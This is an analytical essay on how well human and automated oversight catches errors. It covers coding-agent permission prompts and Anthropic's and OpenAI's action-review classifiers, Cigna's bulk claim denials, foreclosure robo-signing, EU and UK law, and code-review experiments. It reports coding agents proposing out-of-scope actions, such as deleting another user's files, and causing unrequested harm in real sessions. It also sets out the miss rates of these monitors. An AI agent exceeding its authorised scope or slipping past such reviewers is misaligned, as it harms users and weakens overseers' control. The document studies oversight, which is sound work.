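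Even when checking less is sensible, it changes how much others can rely on an approval. The Swedish trial used a written rule to reduce reading, so anyone can look up which women had one reader and which had two. A reviewer who gradually looks less leaves no such record. Her approvals look the same in the file as they did when she read everything, so others may rely on them as if she still did.

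### Skill after the machine is switched off

Relying on a machine could also make people worse at the work itself, so that they catch fewer faults even when they try. In 2025, researchers studying colonoscopy in Poland reported signs of this. After their centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths, doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the patients they examined without AI than they had before.

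This differs from complacency because the AI was off, so the doctors had nothing to defer to. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. Once the centres could choose whether to use AI, the mix of patients examined without it may have changed, and so may the doctors' workload. The doctors might also have missed the prompts they were used to without losing any lasting ability. A randomised trial that periodically tested the same doctors without AI could separate these explanations.

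If the loss is real, it weakens a common argument for keeping a human in charge, which is that people can take over when the machine fails. Their catch rate from before the machine arrived would overestimate how well they would cope. The MASAI trial can't settle this for mammography, because its radiologists had learned to read without AI. Radiologists who train with AI from the start may never acquire the skill that makes a single human reading worth having.

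## Permission prompts in coding agents

A programmer who uses a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, has a job much like the radiologist's. The agent writes and runs software on her computer, usually without trouble, and she has to notice the rare action that would do damage. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent shows her a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, and goes ahead only if she allows it. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, and one line can delete a folder or publish a password.

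How often prompts appear depends on what the agent may do without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage it can do. The other 720 reached outside the sandbox, so a programmer approving them by hand would have had to stop about once every 14 actions. Many such requests are mundane, such as fetching a web page.

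Permission prompts often give the programmer little to judge. Most prompts in production systems show the raw command on one line, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* ranks this among the least informative designs. If the command runs a script, the line doesn't show what the script contains, so even a programmer who reads it carefully can't see a fault in the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative.

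### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic had reported 93% in March, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for whole tasks. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate for prompts means many people click through them by reflex.

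They may well do so, but a rejection rate can't establish it, because it depends on how many requests are bad as well as on how many bad ones people notice. If 3% of commands are dangerous, users who refuse exactly those and users who refuse 3% at random will both approve 97%, but only the first group's approval is evidence of safety. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approved 99.1% of real requests, more than Claude Code's users did, yet it refused 90.3% of a synthetic set of actions that overstepped what the user wanted. A plan also gives people more to disagree with. A programmer might reject a safe one because she prefers a different design, so the 39% shows that people engage with plans but not how many faulty plans they would catch.

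*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people approved a larger share of AI agents' code as they reviewed more of it. This could mean that the reviewers became less careful or that the code improved.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission prompts. About 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that an agent hardly saves time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so low attention to routine commands might do little harm if people notice the dangerous ones.

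The 97% covers only the prompts that people still answer, and many people have turned off some or all of them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

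### One dangerous command in each session

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions in "auto mode" so that the user doesn't have to.

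The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also published how many commands each stopped that the other did not, and the remaining counts can be calculated from these figures.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

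Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like the complacency psychologists found in people monitoring reliable machines. But fatigue during the session explains only part of the failure, because five in six dangerous commands got through even near the start. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start, which could account for some of the decline.

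If the testers refused 3% of ordinary commands, as Claude Code's users do, their approval of a command multiplied the odds that it was dangerous by about 0.89. This makes approval about as informative as the weak check in the first section's table, which caught a tenth of faults. After 50 prompts the factor would be 0.98, so approval would be almost no evidence of safety.

The table also shows that if either a person or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands that the classifier missed also seem to have been harder for people.

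Such a small gain can take a lot of time. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds to answer. Without a classifier, people would catch one dangerous command for every 100 hours of answering prompts. If a classifier also checked the same prompts, people would catch one dangerous command that it had missed about every 2,400 hours, which is more than a working year.

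These figures describe habitual clicking. A careful reviewer who caught half of what the classifier missed would raise the combined catch rate to about 94%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so they had less reason to worry than a programmer whose company could lose its database. They may also have known too little about the project to recognise some dangers, although Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous. Anthropic did not report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, there is much less evidence for the classifier's 89% catch rate than 1,053 different commands would provide.

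Anthropic also makes the classifier and benefits when people trust it. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The counts could still be accurate, and even considerable bias would not erase a gap of 75 percentage points, but Anthropic chose the commands and the people to compare against.

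### How the classifier does on harder cases

Anthropic's March figures were worse. It tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test couldn't include harmful actions that nobody noticed.

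That version had two stages. The first produced a quick yes or no without reasoning and was biased towards blocking. The second used reasoning to review whatever the first had flagged and could allow it.

| | Missed (52 real cases) | False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

Approval by the quick stage alone multiplied the odds of an overstep by about 0.07, while approval by the full system multiplied them by 0.17. Adding deliberation made the system more lenient, so its approval was weaker evidence that an action was acceptable. Deliberation was still worth having because the quick stage alone blocked one ordinary action in twelve, and many people would switch off a tool that did that.

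In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic said the tool was not a direct substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. In August, Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

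An independent test shows how much permission checking depends on what the user has said. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three coding agents on tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. Each product's own AI checker determined whether to allow the actions its agent proposed.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
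|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

By these counts, the odds that an action was out of scope after approval were 0.85 times the odds before approval for Claude Code, 1.04 times for Codex and 1.15 times for Qwen Code. None of the three checkers clearly distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones.

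The checkers had little chance of catching the out-of-scope actions, because 132 of the 143 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say to delete only her own. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the checker agreed. Stronger models didn't reliably help, and neither did more information about the files, because knowing who owns a file doesn't reveal whether the user meant to include it.

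Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and reran the checkers on the same actions. Claude Code's checker now missed 8% of the out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's missed 20%, and Codex's missed 20–26% across two runs. All three blocked only 2–3% of the authorised actions. These are best-case results, because the researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, and a real user may not think of the rule that turns out to matter.

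The user does know whose files she meant, so a permission prompt could let her catch a fault that no classifier can detect. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether users would catch it, but they found that it was better to include that knowledge in the task instructions. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, so a checker or a person had none to catch.

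### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions it examined and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

Anthropic based these percentages only on sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The comparison is fair only if those systems flag manual and auto mode sessions in the same way. Suppose they flag 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. At the reported rates, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage.

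People also chose which mode to use. Some may have kept manual approval because they were working on production systems, where a mistake does more damage. But auto mode sessions may be longer and give the agent more opportunities to cause harm, which would make the comparison unfair to auto mode. A model graded the harm, and if it tends to miss the same kinds of harm as the classifier, it will overlook some of the harmful actions that the classifier let through. The result suggests that auto mode doesn't do much worse than ordinary users, but it is weak evidence that auto mode more than halves the harm.

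### Fewer decisions or better ones

Some security specialists have given up on approving each action. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, says that people who are repeatedly asked to approve actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* (2026) describes his alternative, in which every agent has its own identity and the person who deployed it remains responsible for its actions. This gives that person a reason to restrict the agent beforehand, though it doesn't catch a bad command. Amazon also sets fixed limits on destructive actions. Google Cloud lets agents handle routine security work under human supervision, without a person approving every step.

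In OpenAI's figures, the automated reviewer refused seven of the 720 actions that reached outside the sandbox. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A user who faces three questions instead of 720 has time to think about each, but she never sees the dangerous actions that the reviewer approved.

Another option is to approve a plan and let the agent carry it out. A plan is easier to understand than a list of commands, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people do read plans. But approval of a plan is evidence about the agent's steps only if the agent follows the plan. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had approved an action, and the agent then did something the programmer didn't expect.

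It is also unclear whether people make better decisions when they have fewer to make. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language.

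| Who decided | Average prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model first, then the participant for doubtful actions | 10 | 54% |
| Rules the participant had set in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

In the second group, the model sent participants all seven overreaching actions and only three legitimate ones. They still blocked no more of the overreaching actions than people who answered every prompt. In the third group, participants could set a rule for each of four kinds of action, telling the assistant to take it without asking, ask first or never take it. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment ended, so comparisons with the other groups are less reliable.

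Yan's study doesn't settle the argument about fatigue, because 18 prompts in a couple of minutes would hardly tire anyone. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. Of the participants who answered every prompt, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would want. But people who decided on every action caught a far larger share than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The plain wording may have helped, as may the fact that more than a third of the actions deserved refusal. Yan's participants also knew what the user had asked for that day, so they could compare each action with the request.

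In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) want developers to redesign human review before concluding that people can't do it. They suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes at once, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. For important decisions, they would have the reviewer write down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. Employers could plant known errors and give a reviewer a break when she misses one. They could also assign the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work, unlike a programmer who is waiting for the agent to finish.

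Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike tools that slow them down, and that recording how carefully employees review is a form of surveillance. They cite earlier research supporting these measures but don't test them together on coding agents. They also warn that developers who count approvals as successes could train agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

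Salerno and colleagues propose that the prompt show whether an action is reversible and let the user reject a whole approach as well as a single command. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may click "allow" out of fatigue. The "don't ask again" button turns such a click into a standing rule.

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Willison objected that AI-based protections are unpredictable by nature and said he still wanted coding agents to run in a robust sandbox by default. A sandbox enforces its limits without relying on anyone's judgement or attention, and it doesn't get worse after 50 prompts. But someone has to set those limits correctly, and agents need to go beyond them for some useful work. In the OpenAI sample, the sandbox contained 93% of the actions, and a person or another model still had to judge the rest.

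## Doctors, bank officers and officials who sign off in bulk

A programmer who approves a dangerous command may lose her own files, but many other people approve decisions about strangers, often because a law or contract requires a qualified person to consider each case. For example, an insurer's doctor signs a refusal to pay, or a bank officer swears that a borrower has defaulted. Two American examples are unusually well documented, because journalists saw one company's internal spreadsheets and a lawyer questioned the other company's signing officer under oath. Both involved simpler technology than today's AI, but they raise the same problem.

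### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

Many US states require a company doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, which investigated the insurer Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, reported that processing such a rejection can cost a few hundred dollars. For a cheap test, Cigna often spent less by paying the claim than by rejecting it.

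Cigna changed this with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks the procedure on a bill against the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Cigna pays if they match and otherwise sends the claim to one of its medical directors, who signs the denials in batches. Former employees said the directors never opened the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

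Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace. Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

Cigna called the news coverage misleading. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, the review happens after treatment, so it denies nobody care, and doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It also says the software pays 94% of the claims automatically and medical directors review the rest. In an earlier version of the reply, Cigna (2023) said the software was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm.

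No medical director sees the payments that make up the 94%. To judge what the directors contribute, we would need to know how often they disagreed with the software about the other 6%. If they signed whatever it sent them, their signatures did not change the odds of a wrongful denial.

Most of the denials could still have been correct. Cigna's staff had thought about the list, much as Anthropic's researchers thought about the principles they gave their feedback model. The list accepted more than 200 diagnosis codes for a vitamin D test, but it couldn't cover anything the codes left out. ProPublica describes a patient with bone pain whose $350 test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, though the patient could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer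 found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor apparently reviewed the case more deliberately than the first, but looked for an earlier deficiency instead of considering whether the patient needed the test.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, saying their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna answered that its directors did decide, using the software. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that this promise doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

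At that stage the court had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so it ruled only on what would follow if they were. It also dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits, because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), by August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers were still questioning witnesses, in coordination with a similar case in Connecticut. The parties proposed that the patients file their argument for a class action by 29 October. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027.

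### Sworn statements that nobody had read

In 2009 the mortgage company Fannie Mae tried to foreclose on Nicolle Bradbury's home in Denmark, Maine. It asked the court to rule without a trial, relying partly on an affidavit from an officer of GMAC, which serviced the loan. An affidavit is a sworn statement that can take the place of a witness. In foreclosure affidavits, signers typically swore that they personally knew the facts of the loan, and a notary certified that they had sworn this in person.

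Bradbury's lawyer got permission to question the officer. Legal Newsline's *Maine SC refuses to sanction GMAC in foreclosure case* reports that the officer didn't read the affidavits he signed or review the attached exhibits, and checked only the calculation of the amount owed. His signature was therefore some evidence of that amount but not of anything else in the affidavits. International Business Times' *GMAC showed bad faith in Maine foreclosure* reports that he signed about 400 documents a day and did not appear before the notary.

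The trial judge found that GMAC had acted in bad faith. According to the ABA Journal's *Humble Maine Home, Ex-Lender Lawyer at Epicenter of Storm Over Defective Docs*, he refused to allow the foreclosure without a trial and ordered GMAC to pay $27,000 for the work of exposing the affidavit, but did not hold it in contempt. Maine's highest court declined to add sanctions.

Similar testimony elsewhere led several large companies to suspend foreclosure sales in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*. Bank of America said it had reviewed its court foreclosures and found no problems, but would resubmit 102,000 affidavits, according to the housing department's inspector general, HUD OIG (2012). The banking regulator FDIC (2011) reported enforcement orders against the 14 largest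 mortgage servicers. In 2012 five of the largest agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states.

Regulators did not find widespread foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Most of the borrowers had probably defaulted, so most of the unread affidavits were probably right about that. Their accuracy came from the bank's records and the borrowers' circumstances, and the officers' signatures added almost nothing. If the bank had recorded a borrower's payments wrongly, an officer would have signed that affidavit too.

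### Why organisations want the signature anyway

A signature can make the signer responsible even when it provides no evidence about the case. A GMAC officer who swears to a false statement exposes himself and his employer to punishment, even if the court could have learned everything he told it from a printout.

Liability can improve the evidence by giving people a reason to read what they sign. That works only if they have enough time to read and expect someone to check. Despite the oath, GMAC's officer didn't read the 400 affidavits he signed each day, perhaps because for years nobody had asked him whether he did.

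The signature did help expose the practice, though, because it gave Bradbury's lawyer a named person to question, whose answers discredited the affidavit. With an unsigned printout, he would first have had to find out who at GMAC knew how the company produced it. So it can be useful to require a responsible signatory who adds no evidence, as long as nobody treats the signature as a second opinion. But courts that granted foreclosures based on these affidavits did treat them as evidence.

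Responsibility can also fall on someone with little control over the decision. A medical director signed the letter to the patient with the vitamin D deficiency, but other people at Cigna had chosen the procedures on the list and designed a process that kept her from seeing his file.

### When the law counts a person as involved

European law has tried to separate real review from bulk sign-off. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, people can contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

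Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If one click counted as human involvement, a company could avoid its safeguards by adding a nominal reviewer, without making any decision more carefully. EU data protection authorities therefore said in their guidelines on automated decisions that the reviewer needs the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. A medical director who never sees the patient's file would fail that test no matter how long she spent on each case.

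Courts have similarly found that a company can't always escape Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered Uber's decisions to block drivers accused of fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions, but the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

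The UK rewrote its version of the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The act also allows more solely automated decisions than before, provided that people can obtain human intervention and contest the result, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. Companies may therefore be less tempted to pretend that a person reviewed a decision, because automated decisions now face fewer restrictions.

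Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

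Making staff aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, because the research on pilots and other operators found that instructions and training did not prevent it. The article also doesn't require staff to catch any particular share of errors. A bank could give its staff a clear display, a course on automation bias and an override button, and they might still approve nearly everything.

The AI Act as passed in 2024 would apply most of these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Article 22 of the GDPR binds a bank in December 2026 with or without that postponement, but Article 14 of the AI Act may not. Article 22 also covers simpler software, because it applies to automated processing. A fixed list of codes like Cigna's is automated processing, but it would probably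 not count as AI under the AI Act, which is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

### Recruiters and bankers given unfair advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI system. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic one that discriminated.

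The participants were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, so their agreement was no evidence that the advice was fair. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but the participants' own prejudices still affected them.

This is better evidence about oversight than an opinion survey, because the researchers varied the fairness of the advice and observed what professionals did with it. But an experiment can't reproduce the consequences of a real hire or loan, and someone who works with one system for months might learn its tendencies.

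Discrimination is also hard to see in a single recommendation. A recruiter who sees the system recommend one man over one woman can't tell whether it would still have recommended him if their names had been swapped. Someone who compared thousands of recommendations could see the pattern. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the system. More time per case would not have given participants the comparison they lacked or changed their priorities.

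### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argues that the evidence doesn't support their assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. He also argues that the policies do harm. They let an agency defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and they make the public feel safer than it should. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

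Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve that justification.

One reply is that the policies fail because they don't specify what an overseer needs. Sterz and colleagues present their four conditions as sufficient as well as necessary. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues explain them as follows in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). Causal power means being able to intervene. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise and reduce a risk. Self-control means being in charge of one's own actions, which a drunk or exhausted person may not be. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly.

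These conditions distinguish failures that look the same on file. Cigna's directors lacked epistemic access because they signed without the patient's records, and telling them to take more care would have achieved little until they were shown those records. GMAC's officer could presumably have opened the exhibits and refused to sign, so his case looks more like a failure of intention, although the volume of documents discouraged reading. The participants in the Commission's experiment could reject the advice, but they couldn't easily see that it was unfair and didn't always consider fairness part of their task.

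Appearing to meet the four conditions doesn't guarantee a good catch rate. The radiologists who missed 30% of the planted cancers in their clinic had the images, the authority to recall a patient and good reason to care. Either they lacked one of the conditions in a way nobody could see, or the conditions are not sufficient. The list is more useful to an organisation for showing that oversight can't be working than for showing that it is.

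Even people who are willing to check carefully need a task they can manage. Faas and colleagues gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for two exercises with 41 answers each. That allowed under 15 seconds per answer, about twelve times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on a claim. Participants often tried to check everything, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades.

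Green's proposal and this reply are compatible. An agency that had to justify its oversight in advance could use the four conditions to decide what to examine, but it would still have to measure whether its officials catch mistakes. Green's objection remains strong against any rule that accepts an official's presence in place of that measurement, even if the official has an override button.

### What the records of a review can show

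Time per case is most useful for showing that no review took place, as with the two-second approval of a lease. An average doesn't show how the time was distributed, though. Cigna's would be the same if its doctors had spent five minutes on one claim in 250 and no time on the others, but 99.6% of the denials would still have gone unread. By contrast, GMAC's officer, at 400 documents in an eight-hour day, had 72 seconds for each, so without his testimony someone might think he had given each a quick review.

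Reversal rates can show that somebody had the power to change a decision and used it, but a low rate is as ambiguous as the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. Reversals on appeal also cover only the people who appeal. Cigna expected 5% of patients to challenge a PxDx denial. A congressional letter to the company, reported by ProPublica, cited a reversal rate of about 80% for another kind of denial, the refusal to authorise treatment in advance. If PxDx appeals succeeded as often, 1,000 denials would produce 50 appeals and 40 reversals. An insurer could then report that 96% of its denials stood, while a critic could report that 80% of appealed denials were reversed. Neither figure measures how many of the 950 unchallenged denials were wrong. Estimating that would require re-examining a random sample of them.

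Written reasons are better evidence that someone reviewed the case when they mention something the reviewer could have learned only from the file. "Not medically necessary" fits any denial. The second letter to the patient with bone pain referred to his earlier records, which suggests that somebody had looked at them, though it doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. Specific reasons are weaker evidence of human review when a language model can read the file and draft them for a person to sign.

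The organisation under scrutiny usually keeps all these records itself. Three of the six patients in the California case lost the right to challenge PxDx because a Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter, and that there were no such letters for their claims. The patients suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of the software, but had no evidence. The court may well have been right, but it relied on Cigna's account of its own records, and the patients had no independent log to check that account against.

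## Reviewers who set out to check

Cigna's doctors and GMAC's officer barely looked at what they signed, so their cases show little about how well people check work when they try. In several experiments, reviewers had the work itself and minutes rather than seconds to judge it. They still missed many faults, often after considerable effort.

### Seventy-one faults that passed the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and each participant decided when to hand it over. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and passed those tests but contained a fault in two. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the supplied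 tests covered only basic functionality.

The experiment produced 71 usable cases of hidden faults. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got towards fixing them.

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| The code contained a fault that the supplied tests missed | 71 |
| The participant did some checking beyond those tests | 65 |
| The checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
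| It produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| The participant recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| The participant then fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by other routes, such as reading the code and editing it directly. That makes 28 in all, or 39%.

In the refund task, someone could check conscientiously and still learn nothing about the fault. The code had to add up what each member of a club owed, counting approved charges, ignoring cancelled ones and subtracting refunds. The agent's version ignored refunds. A participant who tested a cancelled charge was checking a real requirement, but the code handled cancellations correctly. The test would pass whether or not refunds worked, so passing it left the odds of a refund fault unchanged. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would reveal the fault, because correct code returns zero and the faulty code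 returns $50.

Most of the unsuccessful checks were generic. In 23 cases, participants only did things like rerun an existing example or ask the agent to "check" its work. Such checks led to at most one of the 28 fixes. In five other cases, the participant produced a result that exposed the fault but didn't see what it meant.

Participants submitted 61% of the faulty code with the fault still in it. If they never rejected sound code, their acceptance cut the odds of a hidden fault by about 40%. That is stronger evidence than a click on a permission prompt, but weak for a review that took nearly eight minutes on average.

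The 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund fault, but only one of 12 fixed a fault in code that merged overlapping class times. The fault was that the code also merged back-to-back classes, so to find it a participant had to test one class ending at ten and another starting at ten in the same room. The tasks were also short and artificial, and one participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes.

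### Time, pauses and confidence

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Part of that gap arises because someone who finds a fault then has to repair it. But participants spent longer on the class times, where almost everyone failed, than on the refunds, where most succeeded (8.7 minutes compared with 6.1). A long review may mean that the reviewer was careful or that the problem was hard.

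Participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed the fault, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, or just waiting for the agent to rewrite something. Typing speed, cursor movement, heart rate and eye movements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure. An employer who monitored how busy reviewers looked would learn little about how many faults they caught.

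Confidence was no better a guide, as participants rated theirs at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, averaging 4.1 for the faults they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a fault probably makes people feel thorough. Participants who generally rated themselves as thorough also didn't check more than those who rated themselves lower.

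Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same misplaced confidence in a larger group. They showed 86 programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both judgements. At those rates, approval lowers the odds that an assertion is wrong by about 30%. Plain-English explanations gave no overall benefit, and poor ones made people more confident but less accurate.

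More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden faults in the agent experiment. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. It seems that people needed to understand the code, and that being used to delegating it didn't make up for not understanding it.

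Participants also improved after Dissanayake and colleagues showed them the results of their first three tasks. The share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checking about as often in the second round as in the first (91% of cases, compared with 92%), but they recognised the fault more often (54% of cases, compared with 31%). Practice may explain some of the improvement, but one participant who had expected to pass all three tasks began to suspect traps after failing one.

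The suspicion may not last. When a hidden fault came directly after code that had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct piece of code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the drop could be much smaller than it looks.

### Faults that suit the reviewer's habits

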